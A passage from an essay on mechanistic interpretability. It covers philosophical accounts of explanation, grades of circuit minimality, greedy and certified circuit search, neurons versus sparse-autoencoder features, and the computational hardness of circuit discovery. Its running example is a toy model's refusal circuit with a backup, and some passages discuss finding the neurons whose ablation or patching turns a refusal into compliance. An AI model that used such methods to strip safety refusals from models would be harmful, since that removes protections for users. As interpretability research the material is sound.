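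Proportionality gives a different answer from Strevens about the backup. "A was on" is too specific, like "scarlet", because the model would still have refused with A off. "A or B was on" is proportional, so B enters the explanation as one of two ways to meet the same condition. Strevens is suspicious of such either/or statements. He requires that the processes an explanation groups together be physically similar, so a rock and a sonic boom cannot jointly count as "the" cause of broken bottles. If A and B do much the same computation, we could reasonably group them. If B is a keyword filter and A responds to the meaning of the whole request, grouping them would hide a difference that matters when a harmful request doesn't contain the keywords.

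### Explaining with falsehoods

Besides leaving things out, scientists often state things they know to be false, such as that a surface has no friction. Strevens argues that these idealizations are harmless when they are false only about factors that make no difference, and that readers can even learn from them that those factors don't matter.

Angela Potochnik defends a more liberal view in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). She argues that scientists routinely, and rightly, idealize even factors that make a difference. People with limited minds understand a complex world by grasping causal patterns, and they can sometimes see a pattern only by describing the system as if other influences were absent. One of her cases is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders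 and flies. On Strevens's theory, an explanation that covers such different processes is shallow by itself. Potochnik replies that the scientists who use the equations do not treat them as shallow.

Circuit research depends on idealizations too. In testing the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues treated the heads outside it as if their output did not depend on which name was repeated. It does depend on that slightly, which is probably one reason the circuit performed worse than the full model. Strevens could accept this idealization if the question is which name the model ranks higher and the omitted heads never change that ranking. Potochnik could accept it even if those heads sometimes change the ranking, as long as it helps show the pattern of finding the repeated name and outputting the other.

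Her argument also supports describing the toy model as if A were its only route to refusal. This description is false, but it highlights the pattern that holds on every ordinary run. It would mislead an engineer who ablated A to stop the refusals, because B would switch on and the model would keep refusing. Anyone who gives an idealized explanation therefore needs to say which part is false and what the explanation can safely be used for.

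### Minimal models

Philosophers of science also use "minimal" in a sense unrelated to the number of parts. *Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) discusses very simple models that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of very different systems. In one, point particles hop between the sites of a hexagonal grid, and their average motion reproduces the flow of real fluids, though real fluids contain no such grid. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation lies in physicists' demonstration of why a whole class of systems, including the grid and real fluids, behaves alike on a large scale whatever the small-scale details, rather than in features the model shares with real fluids.

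Physicists have a well-developed method for showing which details don't matter, the renormalization group, which repeatedly averages over small-scale structure and tracks what remains. It explains why magnets and fluids behave similarly near their critical points. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, finds a comparable kind of explanation in neuroscience. Some computations recur across many neural systems, and she argues that researchers explain them by showing that they encode information efficiently, with little reference to the underlying mechanism.

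A minimal-model explanation of refusal would cover a class of networks, some with a backup and some without, and show why they all refuse. It might show, for example, that training penalises compliance with harmful requests regardless of which components produce it. That explanation would include neither A nor B. There is some evidence that networks form such classes. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components carrying it out changed. A minimal-model explanation would still need to show why this variation in components does not matter.

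Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, doubts that a model can explain its target merely because the details that differ between them are irrelevant. If belonging to the same class were enough, the fluid would help to explain the grid model just as the grid model helps to explain the fluid, but it does not. Lange also argues that the proposal risks becoming the view it rejects, on which a model explains because it shares features with its target. The objection matters when researchers train small networks as stand-ins for large ones. If Lange is right, we need to know what the two have in common beyond similar behaviour.

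### The explanatory virtues framework

So far each rule has sorted relevant details from irrelevant ones. Another approach is to compare whole explanations by a list of good qualities. Two companion papers apply it to neural networks. The first, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defines the field by four conditions on its explanations. They must be

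- model-level, which means about the network and not, say, the method of sampling words from it;
- ontic, referring to real entities inside the network;
- causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect;
- falsifiable, yielding predictions that a test could refute.

An ontic explanation must meet a stricter standard than the behavioural tests used on circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the network's activations at each layer, so an explanation that gets the right outputs by different steps would fail.

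The second paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, is about which explanations to prefer among those that meet these conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. From Bayesian accounts they take accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the data), precision (how specific its predictions are) and the explanation's prior probability. They also give an explanation extra credit for connecting several observations rather than only predicting each one separately. From Thomas Kuhn they take consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when the explanation was devised). From Karl Popper and David Deutsch they take falsifiability and being hard to vary. From the fourth tradition they take the idea that an explanation is better if it appeals to general laws.

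They mark three of these as the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. For the last they give a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is its accuracy and k(E) its complexity. The formula makes the fate of the backup depend on the data. If the data contain only ordinary runs, mentioning B raises k and leaves the accuracy unchanged, so B should go. If they include runs with A ablated, an account without B wrongly predicts compliance, and its accuracy on those runs collapses. B is then worth its cost in complexity.

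Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard explanatory virtues as signs of truth, so they disagree with van Fraassen about simplicity. Their position may rest on their view of training, in which a network that performs well on new data has learned regularities in its training data and compresses them in its internal structure. A compressed explanation therefore has some chance of matching that structure. They admit that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Even where the argument holds, it favours explanations that use regularities, and these may not be the ones that name the fewest components.

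They then use a rubric, rather than calculations from the formulas, to judge how well four existing methods take the virtues into account.

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering: group similar inputs or activity patterns | Testable; the number of clusters controls simplicity | Gives no causal mechanism; rarely accurate for a complex model |
| Sparse autoencoders: learn features of which only a few are active at once | Accuracy and simplicity; one set of features serves many inputs | Some features have little effect on behaviour; researchers enlarge the set without clear justification |
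| Circuits | Causal and testable, including under interventions | Researchers study behaviours one at a time, with few general laws about which circuits to expect |
| Compact proofs: use an explanation to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy | Reward accuracy (a tighter limit) and simplicity (a cheaper proof) directly | Nobody yet knows how to get informative limits for much larger models |

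One criticism of circuits is that finding a separate minimal circuit for each behaviour can produce a poor explanation of the network as a whole. Induction heads, for instance, take part in many tasks. A search that minimises each circuit separately does not favour reusing them, even though reuse would shorten the combined explanation.

Simplicity is the hardest virtue to define, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the choice of a measure an open question. They distinguish parsimony, which is the number of entities in an explanation, from conciseness, which is the length of its description in bits, and from complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Parsimony depends on what counts as one entity. The refusal score, for example, is a single entity, or 100 if we count the heads that feed it. Conciseness gives a clearer result. Specifying which 50 of the 100 heads are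 on a list takes about 96 bits, while "all of them" takes almost none, so the description that covers twice as many heads is much shorter. Judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features has already given researchers a principled way to choose how many features to learn, and let them avoid needlessly splitting one feature into several.

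## Choosing what "minimal" means and what is counted

Description length may prove the better measure, but most circuit researchers count components. By that count, a circuit might be minimal because no single component can be removed without breaking it, or because no smaller circuit in the network does the same job. Its size also depends on which inputs it has to handle and on what counts as one component.

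### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues start from a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, which the researcher chooses. The test might require the circuit's score for the correct answer to stay within 2 points of the network's on certain inputs. A circuit that passes is

- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any one component makes it fail;
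- subset-minimal if removing any group of components, large or small, makes it fail;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

Each grade is stricter than the one before it. To separate them, Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. A signal therefore cancels itself (x ⊕ x = 0), and a 0 changes nothing. The nodes compute

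v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The network outputs x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. A removed node contributes 0. A circuit is faithful only if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Circuit | Output | Effect of removing nodes | Strictest grade it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ to v₆ | x₂ | Without v₁ the output is 0; without v₆ it is still x₂ | Quasi-minimal |
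| v₁ to v₅ | x₂ | Without v₁: 0. Without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without v₄ or v₅: x₁ | Locally minimal |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂ | Without v₁: 0. Without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without both v₂ and v₃: x₂ | Locally minimal |
| v₂, v₄ | x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ | Without v₂: x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without v₄: x₁. Without both: 0 | Subset-minimal |
| v₁ | x₂ | Without v₁: 0 | Cardinally minimal |

If we remove v₂ and v₃ together from the three-node circuit, v₁ alone still gives the right output every time, but someone who tested the circuit by removing one node at a time would conclude that it needs all three. The same is true of the five-node circuit, which Hadad and colleagues present as only quasi-minimal although it meets their definition of local minimality.

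None of the four grades requires completeness. In the refusal model with a backup, the circuit containing both A and B is not even quasi-minimal, because the model still refuses when only one of them is removed. A alone is cardinally minimal, and so is B alone, although B does nothing on an ordinary run. A circuit can therefore meet even the strictest grade without producing the behavior in the intact network.

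### Greedy removal

Most automatic methods look for small circuits by greedy removal. The basic version makes a single pass through the components, as ACDC does with edges, and keeps only those whose removal breaks faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues compare this with a version that needs fewer faithfulness checks and a more thorough one. The table gives the number of checks for a network of n components, and for the 32,000 edges that Conmy and colleagues searched in GPT-2 small.

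| Version | Checks for n components | Checks for 32,000 edges | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search: remove the first half of the list, then more if the rest is faithful or less if not | About log₂ n | 15 | Ends at a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Single pass | n | 32,000 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way |
| Repeated passes, until a whole pass removes nothing | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to 512 million | Ends at a locally minimal circuit |

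Further passes can help because a component that was essential at first may become removable once others are gone. Suppose the circuit's score may differ from the network's by at most 1, and that component a adds 2 to the score while b subtracts 1. On the first pass, removing a would lower the score by 2, so a stays. Removing b raises the score by only 1, so b is removed. On the second pass, a can be removed too, because that leaves the score only 1 below the network's.

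On the XOR network, the single pass and the repeated passes both return the five-node circuit, whatever order they follow. They can drop v₆, but removing any other single node after that breaks the circuit. The binary search needs two checks. It returns the whole network if its list starts with v₁, but only v₁, v₂ and v₃ if the list starts with v₆. That circuit is smaller than any the thorough search can find here, because the binary search removes nodes in batches.

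The problem also arises outside XOR. Hadad and colleagues construct infinitely many small networks in which two components cancel by subtraction, so the output changes if we remove either one alone but not if we remove both. Language models also contain components that oppose each other, such as the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, although these do not cancel exactly.

### Monotonicity and blocking sets

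A faithfulness test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR test is not monotonic, since v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. With a monotonic test, a single pass of greedy removal always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, and let c be a component of C that is not in C′. When the algorithm tried removing c, the remaining components still included all of C′, so by monotonicity they were faithful. The algorithm would therefore have removed c, which contradicts c being in C.

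Hadad and colleagues also describe a kind of test that is monotonic. The circuit must agree with the network on every input in a range, whatever values replace the removed components, as long as those components could take such values on inputs from that range or a wider one. Returning a component to the circuit restores its genuine value, which the test had already tried as a replacement, so a circuit that passed still passes. The proof also assumes that components can take their possible values in any combination. Many networks will violate this assumption, for instance if two neurons copy the same input and so always have the same value.

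A subset-minimal circuit can still be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a model refuses when a score reaches 10, one strong head adds 10 to the score, and 50 weak heads add 0.2 each. If greedy removal tries the strong head first, it discards that head because the weak heads still add up to 10. It then has to keep all 50 weak heads, although the strong head alone would have been enough.

To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components without which no circuit is faithful. With a monotonic test, a group is a blocking set if removing it makes the full network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. Conversely, any circuit that does so is faithful, because the components outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set. The smallest set of components that includes a member of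 every blocking set is therefore a cardinally minimal circuit.

In the example, the strong head and any one weak head form a blocking set, since the other 49 weak heads reach only 9.8. There are 50 such pairs, and the strong head belongs to all of them, so that head alone is the smallest circuit. To find it, the algorithm would test removing each head and then each pair, which takes 51 + 1,275 tests, while greedy removal takes 51. After each round, the algorithm computes the smallest set of heads that includes at least one from every blocking set found so far, and stops if that set is faithful. If the researcher runs out of time first, the size of the latest set is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

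### Circuits that must survive small changes to the input

Researchers usually test faithfulness on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that also stay faithful on every input close to the sample. They used a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and used the verifier to prove that the network's and circuit's scores for the correct class never differ by more than the tolerance.

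Their smallest classifier reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has 34 neurons, including its ten outputs. They ran single-pass greedy removal on 100 batches of three images, first with ordinary testing on the images themselves and then with the verifier. The circuits found with ordinary testing averaged 12.6 neurons and took 0.3 seconds to find, but only 19% of them stayed faithful when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. The circuits found with the verifier all stayed faithful under those changes, by construction, but they averaged 15.8 neurons and took 612 seconds to find.

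The certified circuits differed from the ordinary ones mostly by having extra neurons. On average, a certified circuit contained 4.1 neurons that the ordinary one lacked, and lacked only 0.8 that the ordinary one contained. The same was true of three image networks whose components were filters (units that each detect one pattern across an image). In TaxiNet, a network that guides aircraft along a taxiway, the average circuit grew from 5.8 to 6.8 of the network's eight filters, and fewer than 10% of the ordinary circuits passed the stricter test. So a circuit that is minimal for three images is often too small for the images closest to them.

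Hadad and colleagues then varied the MNIST requirements one at a time. The standard setting allows pixel changes of up to 0.01 and requires the score for the correct digit to stay within 2 of the network's own score.

| Requirement | Average neurons in the certified circuit |
|---|---|
| Standard setting | 15.8 |
| Pixel changes up to 0.005 | 14.5 |
| Pixel changes up to 0.05 | 28.8 |
| Score within 0.5 | 22.0 |
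| Score within 3 | 12.3 |
| Correct digit keeps at least half its lead over the runner-up | 12.0 |
| All ten digits' scores within 4 | 28.1 |

The same network can have a certified circuit of 12 neurons or nearly 29, depending on the required coverage and precision. A researcher who only needs to know which digit scores highest can use a much smaller circuit than one who needs every score.

The size of a minimal circuit also depends on the values that replace removed neurons. In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the input fixed and let the removed neurons take any values they could have on slightly altered copies of the image. The certified circuits had 11.3 neurons when pixels could change by 0.005 and 23.2 when they could change by 0.05. Replacement values from a nearly identical image are close to the originals, so removing a neuron this way has little effect. In a combined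 test of both kinds of change, one run produced a certified circuit with no neurons, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from the results.

They also tried the blocking-set method on this network, one image at a time. Checking groups of up to three neurons took thousands of calls to the verifier per image. In some runs, the greedy circuit was as small as the lower bound, so it was cardinally minimal. Verifiers cannot yet do this for large language models, so researchers there still rely on samples and can't guarantee that a circuit will still work after a small change to the input.

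### Neurons or learned features

In language models, researchers also disagree about which components to count. Many had stopped using single neurons as the unit because one neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition: a network with more concepts than neurons has to represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to describe the network's activity using a longer list of features, and then build circuits from those features.

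Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. They tested subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The sparse-autoencoder circuits were no smaller.

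An MLP first computes a long list of neuron activations and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because researchers counted the entries of the output vector, rather than the activations, as neurons. When Arora and colleagues did the same, the circuits were about 100 times larger than when they counted the activations, although both sets of circuits described the same MLPs. The nonlinear step acts on each activation separately, which may be why the network stores information in single activations but need not align it with single entries of the output.

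Arora and colleagues ranked components by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top k. With a common scoring method, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits, but a more accurate method closed the remaining gap. So some of a circuit's apparent size may come from errors in ranking its components.

Feature counts are also incomplete, because a sparse autoencoder reproduces the network's activity only approximately. What it misses goes into an error term, which could enter a circuit as a node in this comparison even though nobody can interpret it. Neurons need no such term, but a count of neurons omits the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections instead, they had to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness.

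In Arora and colleagues' example of two-step reasoning, the size of the explanation depends on whether its parts are neurons or groups of neurons. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found a circuit of 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons.

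### Does a neuron have one job?

A count of neurons is more useful if each one has a describable role. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most do. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the image circuit that first suggested superposition, but he now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

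A neuron's apparent second function is often an extension of its first. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either string. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. What a single neuron detects can also be broader or narrower in different networks. In his image models, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds.

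Whether a neuron has one job also depends on whether we look at its input or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the answer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

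They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. So the circuit for a fact may be large even if its individual neurons are readable. An engineer who wants to remove the fact has to deal with all of those neurons, but someone who only wants to know roughly how the model recalls it can read a few.

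Goodfire researchers have tried to measure how many neurons a model needs in general, rather than for one behaviour. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each token passes through a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, and the model's prediction error (loss) rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% excludes a shared expert, which is always active and which they left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, included the shared expert in the count, which raised the proportion kept to about 18%.

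inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so by that measure the larger models look simpler. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, and the number it needs per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For anyone who has to inspect the neurons, the number matters more than the share.

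## What it costs to find a minimal circuit

Nobody can find a minimal circuit in GPT-2 small by testing every subset of its 144 attention heads, because there are about 2 × 10⁴³ of them. But some search problems can be solved quickly without checking every candidate. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) gives the example of road maps. The number of possible routes between two places can grow exponentially with the size of the map, yet navigation software finds the shortest one quickly. Whether a similarly fast method exists for finding minimal circuits is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

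Ramaswamy asked this question about animal brains. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked it about multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up the MLP layers of a transformer. In their networks, each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs the result if positive and 0 otherwise. The network's answer is 0 or 1. They remove a neuron by setting its output to 0. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same answer as the network on every listed input (a local circuit) or every possible input (a global circuit).

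### Easy to check, hard to find

We can check whether a circuit gives the same answer as the network on a certain input by running both and comparing, which takes time roughly proportional to the number of connections. This check is in P, the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Complexity theorists call these problems tractable.

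Now suppose we ask whether the network contains any sufficient circuit of at most 50 neurons for that input. If someone showed us one, we could check it as before. Problems belong to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that we can check in polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem there. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), and the hardness results in this section depend on that conjecture or on similar ones.

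The proof works by translating a known NP-complete problem into a question about circuits. The clique problem starts from a list of who knows whom and asks whether some k of the people all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the list into a network with four layers:

1. one input neuron, which is on;
2. a neuron for each person, which the input neuron switches on;
3. a neuron for each pair of people who know each other, which comes on only if both of their neurons are on;
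4. an output neuron, which gives 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on.

If k people all know one another, they form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The neurons for these people and pairs, together with the input and output neurons, make a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. If there is no such group, any k(k − 1)/2 pairs who know each other involve more than k people, so every sufficient circuit is larger.

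For example, suppose there are four people and k is 3, so the budget is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. If Ann, Bob and Cat all know one another and Dan knows only Cat, the first three give a circuit of exactly eight neurons. If the four instead sit in a ring, each knowing only their two neighbours, any three pairs who know each other include all four people, so the smallest sufficient circuit has nine neurons. An algorithm that could always determine quickly whether a sufficient circuit fits the budget could therefore solve the clique problem quickly.

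For other questions about circuits, a "no" is easier to prove than a "yes". An engineer who worries about backups might ask whether the network's answer stays the same no matter which ten neurons they remove from a certain group. One set of ten whose removal changes the answer proves that it doesn't, but confirming that it does may require trying every set. Problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs form the class coNP, and Adolfi and colleagues showed that this one is coNP-complete.

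### A circuit for every input

The search becomes harder still when the circuit has to agree with the network on all possible inputs. Write M(x) for the network's answer on input x, and C(x) for the circuit's. The two problems, each with a limit on the size of C, are

- local: is there a C such that C(x) = M(x)?
- global: is there a C such that, for every x, C(x) = M(x)?

In the local problem, anyone can check a guessed circuit by running the circuit and the network once each. In the global problem, they must also check that the two agree on every input. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ values, or about 10²³⁶, so testing them one by one is impossible. Whether the two agree on every input is a coNP question, and it sits inside the NP question of whether a suitable circuit exists. Problems of this form, "there is a ... such that for every ...", make up the second level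 of the polynomial hierarchy. Theorists believe this level contains problems harder than any in NP.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global problem is complete for this level, again by translation. They start with a logical formula that is always true because its alternatives cover every case. The task is to cut the list of alternatives to a given length while keeping the formula always true. In "it is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Tuesday", we can drop "it is Tuesday". The network built from the formula has a pair of neurons for each alternative and outputs 1 on every input. A global circuit must also output 1 on every input, so a smaller circuit corresponds to a shorter list.

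Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, had already found the same pattern in explanations that cite parts of the input. In one example, a journal's automatic system rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else is in it. For a multilayer perceptron, checking that a proposed reason always forces the decision is coNP-complete, and finding the shortest such reason is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, both tasks are in P. Barceló and colleagues say such differences support the common belief that linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, though they don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability.

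### Small circuits, shallow networks and approximate answers

A hard problem can become manageable if some part of it stays small. In the engineer's question about backups, a group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and we can test each one with a single run of the network. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many other neurons the network has. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the problem's size, k is the quantity that stays small and c is a constant. The function f may grow very quickly, but it depends only on k.

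We might hope for an algorithm of this kind when the circuit we want is small, say ten neurons. Brute force doesn't qualify, because the exponent of n grows with the size of the circuit. Trying every set of ten out of 1,000 neurons would take about 2.6 × 10²³ tests. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no other algorithm qualifies either, unless a standard conjecture about cliques is false. Their translation always produces a network with four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of at most 1, and the circuit's size depends only on k. An algorithm that was fast whenever all these quantities were small would therefore also find small cliques quickly, which theorists consider impossible.

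Finding a minimal circuit is therefore hard even in shallow networks. Depth may still make some questions harder. Barceló and colleagues proved, under further assumptions, that finding the smallest change to an input that alters a network's decision is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. Limiting both the depth and the width of a network does make the search for a circuit fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the total number of neurons, and researchers want to explain large networks.

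Another way out would be to accept a circuit that is only nearly the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues considered several versions of this:

- an algorithm that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit;
- a family of algorithms that come as close as we like in percentage terms, if we allow more time;
- algorithms that are wrong on a few networks, wrong with a small probability, or occasionally slow.

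They report that none of these is possible in polynomial time for sufficient circuits, locally or globally. Their proof about percentages rules out a fast algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the smallest size. It does not by itself rule out one whose circuits are at most, say, twice the smallest size, which might be enough for many users.

### Finding neurons that change the answer

Often the user wants to change what a network does, not find a circuit that reproduces it. An engineer studying refusals might look for the smallest set of neurons whose ablation turns a refusal into compliance, or the smallest set that does so when patched with activity from a request the model answers. Adolfi and colleagues studied both tasks, together with clamping, which fixes neurons at a chosen value. All three are NP-complete for a single input. The approximation results are stronger here: no fast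 algorithm can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest, again assuming a standard conjecture. The clamping problem is hard even in a network with one hidden layer.

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. Given one set of inputs that contain the concept and another set that do not, we can run the network on all of them and list the neurons whose activity is above a threshold on the first set and below it on the second. The table compares this task with the others.

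| Task | On listed inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | In P | Open |
| Find a set of neurons, within a size limit, to ablate, clamp or patch | NP-complete | NP-hard |
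| Confirm that the answer survives any k removals from a group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find neurons that respond to one collection of inputs and not another | In P | Open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. For the robustness problem, Adolfi and colleagues also leave open how well a fast algorithm could approximate the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks the network's answer.

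The third row of the table may matter most in practice, since many circuit researchers want a circuit with nothing superfluous and have no particular size in mind. At least one such circuit always exists, because the smallest sufficient circuit is also subset-minimal. A single pass of greedy removal would find one if the test were monotonic, but it isn't, because returning a neuron with a negative weight to a sufficient circuit can change the circuit's answer.

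Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* that finding a subset-minimal circuit in a network with loops is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP, coNP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is this hard because signals can circulate for a very long time, which makes even predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire PSPACE-hard. Their argument doesn't carry over to a multilayer perceptron, which passes each signal forward once and is quick to run.

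### A search that is fast

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input is in P. The binary search mentioned earlier finds one in about log₂ n tests for n neurons. We list the neurons and imagine removing them one by one from the front. With none removed, the circuit gives the network's answer, and the method assumes that with all of them removed it does not. So at some point, removing one more neuron must make the circuit stop giving the network's answer.

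Suppose a network refuses a request if a score reaches 10, and eight neurons contribute to the score. Neuron 6 adds 10 and each of the others adds 1. We start by removing half the neurons.

| Test | Neurons kept | Score | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 13 | Refuses | Remove more |
| 2 | 7, 8 | 2 | Complies | Remove fewer |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 12 | Refuses | Stop |

The search stops because the network refuses with neurons 6, 7 and 8 but complies with only 7 and 8. It returns the three-neuron circuit and identifies neuron 6 as the breaking point. Ramaswamy, who had proposed a similar search for brains, calculated that a brain with a hundred billion neurons would need only about 40 experiments. Biologists need numbers that low because, for most of the animals he considered, running one experiment per neuron would take longer than the animal's life, even at one experiment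 a second.

The user gets a circuit that certainly works on the chosen input, and one neuron that the circuit certainly needs. But neurons 7 and 8 are unnecessary here, and the user can't tell that from the result. As in the XOR network, the order of the list matters. If we remove neurons from the other end, the search returns neurons 1 to 6, twice as many as before. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a rule of thumb, such as one based on gradients, to steer the search towards smaller circuits, but no such rule guarantees that the result is close to the smallest.

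The breaking point is also specific to the circuit. If we removed the same neuron from the full network, a backup might take over. An engineer who wants to change the network's answer can run a similar search for neurons to patch. The search returns a set that produces the desired answer on every listed input, and identifies one neuron in the set whose patch is needed for at least one of those inputs. That may be all the engineer needs to intervene on known inputs, and none of the hardness results prevent it.

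### Why greedy circuits fail on new inputs

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why, in experiments, a circuit seems to match the network on a test set but behaves differently on other inputs. Their example is ACDC, the edge-removal algorithm of Conmy and colleagues. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look minimal. They argue that this is why greedy methods sometimes give interesting results, and why the circuits often contain superfluous parts, fail outside the test data, and vary so much with the task and the settings.

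The account explains the superfluous parts well, but the failures on new inputs have a simpler cause, unrelated to computing time. ACDC compares the circuit with the network only on the inputs that the researcher supplies, so it can remove edges that matter only on other inputs. A perfect search for the smallest circuit on the same inputs would remove those edges too, and might remove more of them. Complexity theory explains why it would take so much computation to be sure that a circuit works on every input, since the researcher would have to solve a version of the global problem.

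Hadad and colleagues used only a small part of that remedy, and their verifier still made the search about 2,000 times slower in a 34-neuron network. The certified circuits were also larger, so a researcher who needs reliability on new inputs more than a small circuit could keep more components. Without a proof, though, even a larger circuit might fail.

### Does the worst case matter in practice?

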